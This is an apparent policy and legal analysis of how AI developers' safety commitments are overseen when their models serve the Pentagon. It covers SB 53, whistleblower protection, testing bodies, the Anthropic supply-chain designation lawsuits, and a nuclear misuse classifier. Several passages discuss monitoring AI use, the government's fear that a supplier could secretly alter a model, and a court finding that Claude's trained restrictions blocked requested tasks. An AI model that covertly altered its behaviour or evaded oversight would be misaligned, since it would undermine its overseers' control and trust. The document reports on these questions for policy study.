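The exclusion for lawful federal activity would give the company limited help, because it removes certain dangers from the definition of catastrophic risk, while the false statement is about the framework. The section 5(d) exception also looks weak here, because a secrecy clause may require the company to stay silent but is unlikely to require it to say something untrue.

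Anthropic might have a better argument, since it keeps its California framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It could say that a false claim about the policy was not about the framework the law regulates. But the law defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and both documents fit that definition. A false claim about the policy might also count as a false claim about managing catastrophic risk.

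The table applies the law to this claim and three others.

| What the developer does | Probable position under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Announces that its framework covers its government-only models after deciding that it does not | The strongest case for a violation. The evidence would be a corporate decision, which may well be unclassified. |
| States that its government models had "the same rigorous safety testing" as the others | A violation only if the claim is materially false. The vague wording helps the company. Anthropic's June 2025 statement predates the law. |
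| Publishes a framework limited to "publicly deployed" models and leaves out its government models | The statement may be true, but the framework may fail to cover all the developer's frontier models, as the law requires. |
| States that nobody uses its model to track Americans, when somebody does | Probably outside SB 53, because tracking people is not a catastrophic risk. Laws on deceptive business statements might apply. |

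Anthropic's and OpenAI's red lines on surveillance, which are at issue in the Pentagon disputes, are not normally part of their safety frameworks, so California's law on false safety claims would not ordinarily cover them. Even when the law applies, only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, not a customer, a journalist or a person whose data an analyst searched.

### What an employee can safely report

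An employee could supply the written ruling in that example. California law protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe SB 53 was violated and reports it to a government or law enforcement agency. According to the Institute for Law & AI, this lets employees correct false company statements about safety frameworks for the first time, but only by reporting to the authorities.

Employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents have additional protection when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The institute thinks most staff working on AI safety are probably covered, but the wording is open to dispute. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what the company has done, and share the reports with directors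 at least quarterly.

These rules don't protect contractors or outside evaluators, so a METR researcher who saw evidence of a false claim at Anthropic would have less protection than an Anthropic employee who saw the same evidence. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower. A large company may worry more about an employee suing for damages or an injunction.

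None of this permits anyone to give classified information to an uncleared state official. An engineer could tell the attorney general that the company's framework officer had exempted a model, if that fact was unclassified, but could not say which operation used the model. A cleared federal official with authority to receive classified evidence, such as the Pentagon's inspector general, is a safer recipient for it, and SB 53 allows disclosures to federal authorities.

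A separate federal law protects employees of defence contractors who tell an inspector general, a member of Congress or certain other officials about violations of law related to a contract. It does not authorise them to send classified material through ordinary channels. The law refers to contracts and grants, so it may not cover the unusual agreement that OpenAI signed in 2025, and an employee would need legal advice on that point.

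### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act is the closest American equivalent. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act covers far more products and gives its regulator stronger powers over general-purpose models.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, for general-purpose models |
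|---|---|---|---|
| What the authorities can demand | A published framework, transparency reports and incident reports within 15 days | A published framework and incident reports within 72 hours | Technical documents, other information and access to the model for evaluation |
| What they can publish | Anonymised annual totals | Annual reports from a new office in the state's financial regulator | Findings, subject to duties to protect confidential information and security interests |
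| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Main limit for military work | Lawful federal activity, and strict conflict with a federal contract | State law cannot open a federal classified network | Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |

New York's shorter reporting deadline and larger penalty for repeat violations might make companies more careful, but they would not give the state access to the Pentagon's logs. The act's final wording on federal activities is worth comparing with California's, because a small difference could change which models or risks the act covers.

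The word "exclusively" limits the EU exclusion. If OpenAI sells the same model to European businesses and the Pentagon, the military use does not exempt the commercial use. The European Commission can still demand documents about the model and evaluate it. Its findings would also help someone studying the Pentagon's version, at least in judging its abilities.

Claude Gov is harder for European regulators to check. Anthropic supplies it through American classified clouds, so it is apparently not on the European market. If Anthropic sold it to a European defence ministry for military use only, the Act's military exclusion would cover the system. But the exclusion refers to AI "systems", while the Act regulates general-purpose "models" in a separate chapter. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat a developer's later fine-tuning as part of the same model's life cycle. The Commission could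 therefore argue that its questions about the commercial model extend to how the developer made the government variant, though it would still have no practical way to inspect the classified system.

### Whether federal law could displace the state laws

SB 53 does not apply where a valid federal rule preempts, or overrides, it. Congress can preempt it by passing a statute, but a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order.

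The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws through Congress and the courts. In March 2026 it sent Congress a legislative framework that called for preempting burdensome state AI laws, but this had not become binding law when CPO Magazine covered the president's June order on AI and cybersecurity. Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft from the same week that would have temporarily preempted certain state laws. The Justice Department also joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. A ruling against that law would not automatically affect SB 53, which regulates different things.

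OpenAI favours a single federal standard to replace the state laws, while Anthropic opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Anyone relying on SB 53 should check whether Congress has since passed such a law and, if so, whether it keeps the ban on false statements. A federal law could keep the duty to publish a framework but drop the penalty for misdescribing it.

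### The Pentagon's testers and inspectors

The Pentagon can test models in conditions that no state regulator could reproduce, but it discloses much less about the results. After it awarded the four contracts in July 2025, its AI office would not tell a reporter whether or how it had vetted the models beforehand. According to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, an official said the department would assess risks during prototyping and was using "risk management practices", but declined to elaborate.

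Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the office had missed an easy chance to reassure people. He said it could have explained that it would work with the companies on testing without disclosing anything sensitive. He also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their models' weights, which would let the government examine the models much more thoroughly. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights. The other three companies did not respond.

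Khlaaf pointed out that the Pentagon had recently halved the office of its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether military systems work in realistic conditions. A smaller office could still test an important AI system well, but it would have to choose more carefully what to test. Despite the AI office's answer, someone may have tested the models. The court record on Anthropic shows that the Pentagon later tested replacement versions of Claude, though outsiders have not seen the results.

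The Pentagon's inspector general is better placed to investigate a broken promise. The office can obtain department records, subpoena documents from contractors and publish reports. In the mosque search, it could compare the analyst's session with the contract and the agency's legal advice. But the office would need to learn of a possible violation first, and its job is not to enforce a company's usage policy. It would have a clearer case if the contract incorporated the policy or the search broke the law.

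The defence secretary can stop an inspector general's inquiry into sensitive operations or intelligence to protect national security. The inspector general must then notify Congress, so the public could learn that the secretary stopped an inquiry without learning what it was about. The president can also replace the inspector general, as President Trump did in January 2025.

### The civilian testing centre

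The Commerce Department's AI testing centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and later the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its basic legal position has changed less, since it still relies on companies to give it access voluntarily.

Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes agreements under which the centre tests models before release for national security risks, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. CPO Magazine lists Google, Microsoft and xAI among the companies with such agreements. These tests could reveal whether a commercial model had dangerous abilities before the Pentagon adapted it. They do not cover how the Pentagon uses the model, and the agreements do not make the centre responsible for enforcing contract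 terms.

The centre has also been unstable. Chris Fall resigned in July after about three months as director (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). His predecessor had lasted only days. By November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre to report informally to one of its offices, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report. The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

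Reporting to the White House might give the centre more influence and money. Critics worry that it could also lead officials to soften findings that embarrass the administration or the industry. The new reporting line and the lack of publications don't prove that officials have done so, but without published results, outsiders cannot compare the centre's findings with what the companies and the Pentagon say.

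### The White House's secret testing framework

On June 2, 2026, the president ordered a new process for testing the most capable models. The order followed Anthropic's decision to limit the release of Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Agencies had 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for companies.

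Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) lists the Treasury secretary and the directors of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) as responsible for the benchmark. After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian regulator. The NSA is also part of the Pentagon, so its tests may be independent of the developer but not of the military customer.

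Under the executive order, companies can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). The order does not authorise mandatory licensing. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the benchmark, whose contents are classified, with the EU's published criteria for classifying AI. Publishing a detailed hacking test might help attackers or let developers train a model to pass it, so there is a clear reason to keep the contents secret. It is harder to justify withholding the rules on who gets a result, how long testing takes and what happens if a company declines.

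The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). On August 4, officials met representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. 高 reports that only the attending companies received the details, and that the framework did not cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It was unclear after the meeting whether the text was final. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

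"Voluntary" may also understate the pressure on companies. In June, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, according to 高, and OpenAI restricted the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security.

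In September the president asked companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under another voluntary pact. ABC News reported in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether they did so. Outsiders therefore have little to check yet in the pact or the testing framework. Protect Democracy sued for the government's AI rules in September, and the lawsuit may eventually lead to the release of some of the text.

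### A nuclear test that crossed the classification boundary

Cleared experts can help build safeguards that uncleared staff can operate. In 2025, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, announced one such safeguard, a classifier that distinguishes worrying questions about nuclear weapons from ordinary conversations about subjects such as nuclear power, medicine and history.

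The project had to get round two kinds of secrecy. The NNSA could not give Anthropic's uncleared engineers classified weapons information, and Anthropic did not want to hand its users' private conversations to the government. They dealt with this in stages:

1. NNSA experts tested Claude in a secure environment, beginning in 2024, to learn what a dangerous exchange might look like.
2. The NNSA turned its knowledge into a list of risk indicators that it could share with Anthropic's staff.
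3. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and tested it on artificial prompts, so neither side had to use real conversations.
4. The NNSA helped check the results, and Anthropic then tried the classifier on some of Claude's ordinary traffic.

In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was about 96%.

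These figures need some care. With no false alarms, all the errors were harmful prompts that the classifier missed. An overall error rate of about 4% and a miss rate of 5.2% imply that roughly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful:

0.04 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 0.77

If the test used 300 prompts, only about 70 were harmless. With no false alarms among 70 prompts, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is about 4%, using the same approximation as for session logs (three divided by the sample size). At that rate, 10,000 harmless nuclear conversations would produce 400 false alarms. The true rate may be much lower, but the preliminary test was too small to show that.

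Anthropic's trial on real traffic gave better evidence on both kinds of error. The classifier caught prompts from the company's own testers, who did not know it was running. It also flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East, and further review of the context helped clear them.

Khlaaf criticised the project when Wired covered it in October 2025. She argued that a model might fail the NNSA's tests simply because it had never learned sensitive nuclear information, which would reveal little about whether the testers had asked the right questions. A classifier built from those tests could then miss dangerous questions that nobody had considered. Outsiders cannot check for such gaps because the NNSA's list is not public, and this seriously limits the evidence. The detection rate measures how well the classifier recognises the test prompts, not how fully those prompts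 cover the ways someone might seek help with a weapon.

The method could still help check a government deployment. Cleared reviewers could study prohibited surveillance on the classified network and turn what they learned into unclassified indicators. The developer could use these to build a classifier, and the reviewers could test it on artificial requests and then on real sessions. They could publish its detection and false alarm rates without revealing details of any operation. But unlike the nuclear project, this would require the Pentagon to help write a test for its own misconduct.

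### How secrecy and opaque AI weaken oversight together

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House national security lawyer, explains in *The Double Black Box* (2025) why giving officials clearances may not be enough. National security work is a black box because the public cannot see what agencies do, and AI is a second one because even the people using a system may not understand how it reaches an answer. When an agency uses AI in classified work, overseers with clearances may be able to see what the agency does but still not understand why the system gave the answer it did.

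In the United States, congressional committees, courts, inspectors general and agency lawyers already oversee secret government work on the public's behalf. They see some of the secrets and are supposed to check that officials act lawfully, competently and for good reasons. Deeks argues that AI makes this harder for all of them. A lawyer reviewing a proposed strike can ask a human analyst why a vehicle looked hostile, but if a model made that judgment, its explanation may not match the process that produced its answer. A legislator may have the clearance to read about the system but lack the expertise to question its error rate, and classification rules out consulting most of the outside experts who could help.

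The two problems can make each other worse. A developer might notice a fault in its model without knowing that an agency relies on the model for targeting. Officials might notice odd results but not know how the developer trained the model. Deeks has described technology companies as one of the substitutes that can restrain secret government action. A company is less able to do this when it cannot see how a customer uses its model, which Anthropic has sworn is true in its own case.

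One objection to Deeks's argument is that computers can leave better records than people. An inspector with a complete log can see what an analyst asked for without understanding the model. The argument is therefore strongest when the dispute is about why a model recommended something, or whether it missed a danger.

### What Congress has asked and what it could require

Congress can obtain more information than a private auditor can. Its committees can subpoena companies and officials, hold classified briefings, ask the Government Accountability Office to investigate, and attach conditions to the Pentagon's funding. Individual members can request the same information but generally cannot force anyone to provide it.

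Two sets of letters from March 2026 are useful models for such questions. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked OpenAI for the signed agreement and every modification. She also asked what OpenAI's cleared staff could see, how the company would determine that someone had crossed a red line, and whether it would then cut off the Pentagon's access. She asked Defense Secretary Hegseth for the terms the Pentagon had offered OpenAI and Anthropic, and whether the department used AI to analyse bulk data on Americans. She requested answers by April 6.

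Mark Warner and five other Democratic senators wrote to several companies, including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and xAI, asking for replies by April 3, by classified courier if necessary (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked which models each company had supplied and at what classification levels, and whether cleared engineers had a way to alert uncleared executives to misuse. They also asked whether the contract limited the company's ability to tell congressional committees about unlawful or unethical use. That last question is especially valuable because a company may discover a violation but believe that its contract forbids it to tell anyone who could act.

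No replies to these letters appear to be public, and the later contract releases answered only some of the senators' questions. Some companies may have replied privately, particularly where the answers were classified. A reporter could ask each recipient whether it replied, when, and whether it left any question unanswered, without asking for classified information.

Congress has also questioned the civilian side. Five Democratic senators reportedly wrote to the White House before its August meeting to ask for the criteria for testing models. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that lawmakers had criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". In August, Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports.

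The annual defence authorization bill could turn such requests into duties. Axios reported in April that Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, wanted more transparency about companies' dealings with the Pentagon and better testing before deployment. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress verify AI systems thoroughly before the Pentagon awards a contract. To do that well, Congress would probably need technical staff with security clearances, or the help of another body that has them.

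The target-selection records in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal 2027 could help establish whether a person reviewed the coordinates a model supplied. But the draft is not law, and the House and Senate normally have to agree on a final text. The details to check in that text are who has to keep the records, whether inspectors and committees can get them without the operating unit's permission, and whether the Pentagon must publish an unclassified summary. An existing law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. The president ordered an update to that directive in June, so asking a committee for the date of its latest notification is a simple way to find out whether the rule behind OpenAI's weapons clause has changed.

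## What happens when a commitment and a contract conflict

An AI company's lawyers can compare an agency's draft contract with the company's published commitments line by line, so they may know about a conflict months before any inspector or senator does. Suppose the usage policy forbids tracking people without their consent, but the draft allows any lawful use. The company then has six options.

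| Option | What it costs the company | What outsiders learn | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to sign | The contract, and perhaps other government business | That the terms conflicted, if the company explains its refusal | Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Renegotiate | Time, and the risk that the agency turns to a competitor | Little, unless somebody publishes the new wording | OpenAI, March 2026 |
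| Grant an exception and publish it | Criticism, and requests from other customers for the same treatment | Which rule no longer applies, and roughly to whom | Anthropic's foreign intelligence exception |
| Change the policy for everyone | The promise itself | The new rule, but not whether a contract prompted it | Google's removal of its weapons pledge in 2025 |
| Sign and say nothing | Little at first, but a lot of trust if the terms come out | Nothing | Hard to find by its nature |
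| Terminate an existing contract | Revenue, and possibly a lawsuit | That something went wrong | None known among these companies |

A company can disclose one exception without disclosing another. Anthropic's public page described an exception for foreign intelligence analysis, but by January 2026 its terms for the Pentagon's platform partners also allowed offensive cyber operations. Although Anthropic had never promised to publish every exception, anyone who relied on the page would not have known about this one. It became public only because Anthropic sued the government.

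### How the talks failed

Before the dispute, the Pentagon had few apparent worries about Anthropic. It had used Claude Gov since March 2025, and one of its agencies had cleared the company for top secret work after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon then told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all except the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

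Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft terms from December 4 to March 4. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that it might collect more information about Americans than the user intended when used for surveillance. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

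Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that restricts government use of a supplier's products. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

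Amodei publicly refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he called the two threats contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. He accepted that the Pentagon could choose a different supplier and promised a smooth handover.

He gave different kinds of reasons for his two limits. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that current models are too unreliable to run them. A more reliable model could remove that objection. He opposed mass domestic surveillance because he considered it incompatible with democratic values, and a more accurate model would only make such surveillance more effective. For anyone checking in a few years whether Anthropic has kept its word, a change to the weapons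 limit would therefore be unsurprising, but a change to the surveillance limit would be harder to explain.

### The ban and the designations

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

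Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* disputed his power to do this, arguing that a designation could affect only contractors' use of Claude on Pentagon work. Government lawyers later conceded most of the point. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for other customers. Contractors could also use it under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon security system, unless the Pentagon gave them separate instructions. A company that had read only Hegseth's post might have cut off Anthropic entirely.

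The formal paperwork followed on March 3. It cited two laws and relied on a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before. Anthropic (2026) notes in its appeal brief that it did not receive one of the documents dated March 3 until March 19. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The General Services Administration had already suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform, and the Treasury and State Departments had begun cutting ties. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier, had issued stop-work orders to the company. The Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude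 Supply Label* (2026).

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. In a lawsuit, the company estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government offered no evidence against that estimate. Most of the loss may never have happened, because the California court suspended the measures on March 26. Newsday reported that the administration then removed the labels it had applied under them. It also reported that the Pentagon had cancelled Anthropic's $200 million contract, though government lawyers later argued in California that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts.

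### Two rulings under two laws

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because Congress assigned challenges under one of the laws to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The company won in California and lost in Washington.

The California court ruled on August 27. To prove unconstitutional retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech.

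The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term was reason enough for the designation, whatever the company had said in public. The court disagreed. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone recording a supply-chain concern, and Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute reached the press. His post accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael's memo complained of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The court also thought the government's later work with Anthropic on its Mythos model was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

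The Pentagon also handled the process poorly. Its rules require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it himself. The law required Hegseth to discuss milder measures in his letters to Congress, and he did not. Anthropic had no chance to respond before the penalties began. If it had, it could have corrected the memo's mistaken claim that Anthropic could switch off a deployed model.

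Anthropic won only part of its case. The court rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and it ruled for some agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim steps. It also confirmed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not punish the company for its public criticism.

The appeals court had been more cautious, refusing on April 8 to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during an active conflict.

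On September 25 the judges upheld that designation two to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. The majority opinion, listed by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a security risk. Judge Gregory Katsas gave two main reasons. The restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The Pentagon also could not be sure that the model would perform as needed, because a dispute had arisen over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation.

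| | California ruling | Washington ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on the Pentagon's national security systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, on federal purchases of information technology |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it | Much the same, but also extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
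| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond | No, because it needed one beforehand | Yes, because it had prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on most claims | Lost |

The difference between "adversary" and "any person" explains some of the disagreement. "Any person" certainly covers an American company that argues openly about a contract, while "adversary" is an unusual description of one. The California court was also judging the president's ban and Hegseth's boycott of Anthropic, which went much further than a purchasing decision.

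The courts also interpreted the same events differently. The "dispute" about the overseas operation looks smaller in the California ruling. According to that ruling, an unnamed Anthropic executive had commented to a software vendor, questioning the use of Claude. The record did not establish whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the law or the ethics of the operation. Nobody at Anthropic tried to stop Claude's use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection.

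The California ruling is more convincing on motive, because the officials' own posts and memo complained about Anthropic's public conduct. The Washington ruling is stronger where it treats a refused contract term as a legitimate reason to choose another supplier, but it is less clear why an open refusal should count as a risk that someone will manipulate the software. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own statements described different threats.

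On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with the California ruling.

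CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the full court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

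In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast. The request was still pending when Morse wrote on November 20, and no decision appears to have followed by early December, so the Washington designation stands for now. The California case could change too, because both sides had agreed to pause the government's appeal against the March order until the Washington court ruled. Both dockets are worth checking before relying on either ruling.

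### Why control looks like a security risk

To enforce a red line, a company must know how its customer uses the model and be able to stop a forbidden use. A military customer has good reason to fear both, because the prompts may reveal an operation to anyone who can read them, and blocking them may disrupt it.

Anthropic had given up almost all of this control, since it has no access to Claude once the Pentagon deploys it. That helped the company in California, where the court dismissed the fear that it might shut Claude down during an operation. But without access, Anthropic also could not show that the Pentagon was respecting its two limits, which made its promises to the public look weaker.

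Giving up access did not satisfy the Pentagon either. Its lawyers argued that Anthropic could still "preemptively and surreptitiously alter" a future model before delivery. The California court took this to mean that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation just by accepting the Pentagon's terms in February. It also pointed out that many technology suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update. The appeals court counted the restrictions that Anthropic openly trains into Claude as part of the risk.

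Anthropic's offer to allow exceptions to its rules counted against it. Michael's memo accused the company of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 4 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have meant this as a way to relax its rules in an emergency, but it would feel like a veto to an officer waiting for the company to answer the phone.

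OpenAI's deal does not fit the pattern neatly. OpenAI says it runs its own safety stack for the Pentagon and keeps full discretion over it, which would let its staff interfere with a live system far more easily than Anthropic's could. Yet the Pentagon signed with OpenAI on the day it banned Anthropic. OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes", so officials may have expected it never to block anything they considered lawful. Its control may also be weaker than it sounds. In an internal memo published by The Information, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken Anthropic's customer.

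The Pentagon seems to tolerate a supplier's control over its product as long as it does not expect the supplier to use that control against the Pentagon's wishes. This offers the public little reassurance, because a red line matters most when the company and the government disagree. The appeals ruling could also make keeping such control riskier for other companies. The law the court applied covers manipulation that would "deny" or "disrupt" the use of a product, and a future administration might argue that a filter blocking a lawful request does that.

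Companies could reduce the problem by getting some evidence of how a model is used without having any way to interfere. For example, the Pentagon could send Anthropic monthly totals of the risk scores from Claude Gov's monitor, and a cleared auditor could receive the full scores. Anthropic could also give the Pentagon a written list of every restriction it had deliberately trained into the model, so that testers could look for each one before deployment. The list would not rule out hidden restrictions, but it would make honest misunderstandings less likely.

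These measures would let a company find out that a violation had probably happened and then decide whether to complain or leave, but they would not let it stop the violation.

### Who should decide what the military may do with AI

Even Amodei accepts much of the argument for leaving the decision to elected government, writing that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. The armed forces also buy from many suppliers, and if each set its own rules, a commander would have to remember which company's model each system used before giving an order. Officials may know of threats they cannot describe to a company or a judge, which is partly why the appeals court was reluctant to intervene during a conflict.

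This is a good argument for letting the Pentagon choose a supplier that accepts its terms, which Anthropic never disputed it could do. It does not justify penalties beyond losing the contract. Voters also cannot easily hold a president responsible for surveillance they never hear about. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* argues that courts should defer to the government's expertise but not to a pretext. Here, the expert who assessed the risk was also the official trying to get the company to accept his terms, which makes his assessment harder to trust.

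Supporters of company limits point first to a developer's knowledge of its own product. In an email on January 15, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposals were based on its understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing military expertise. A manufacturer that thinks its product will fail in a certain use can normally decline to sell it for that use. Supporters also cite the First Amendment. *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) contends that it protects Claude's safeguards as design choices, along with Anthropic's speech about them.

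Knowing how a model fails does not qualify a company to decide how much surveillance a democracy should allow. A company can also abandon its limits whenever it likes, as Google did with its weapons pledge. When only one supplier's model is available, that supplier's limits work like a public policy that nobody voted for. Anthropic was close to that position on classified networks at the end of 2025. Competition weakens that power, but it also weakens the limits, because the customer can buy from a company that does not have them.

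Legislation would avoid several of these problems. A statute would bind every agency and supplier, so no company could win a contract by promising less than its rivals. A president could not weaken it by rewriting a directive, and people outside the company and the Pentagon could debate its wording before it took effect. Amodei argued that some mass surveillance, such as the analysis of purchased location data, is legal only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI, and he noted that members of both parties oppose such purchases.

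Congress may take years to pass a law about systems that are already in use. The law might use words as vague as "appropriate", or expressly allow what some companies refuse to do. Compliance with a statute would be no easier to check on a classified network than compliance with a contract, but a violation would at least give inspectors and courts a clear reason to act.

Limits on surveillance are best set by legislation, because how far the government may watch its own citizens should not depend on whose software it buys. Company limits are easier to justify on reliability, because a developer's warning is evidence that the Pentagon's testers should take seriously. Until Congress acts, the most defensible arrangement is to leave each side free to walk away. The supply-risk designation undermines that freedom, because a company that expects to be punished for refusing is more likely to sign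 and say nothing. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises Anthropic's petition as arguing that the ruling leaves American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

### What employees changed

In 2018, employee protests led Google not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition and several resigned. After deciding not to renew, Google published the AI principles that included its weapons pledge.

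Employees had much less effect in 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that nearly 600 of them signed an open letter when news of the likely Pentagon deal leaked. By early May the letter had about a thousand signatures, according to a Google DeepMind researcher who spoke anonymously. Alex Turner, the DeepMind scientist who criticised the deal publicly, said he had spent two months trying to prevent it. Google went ahead and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

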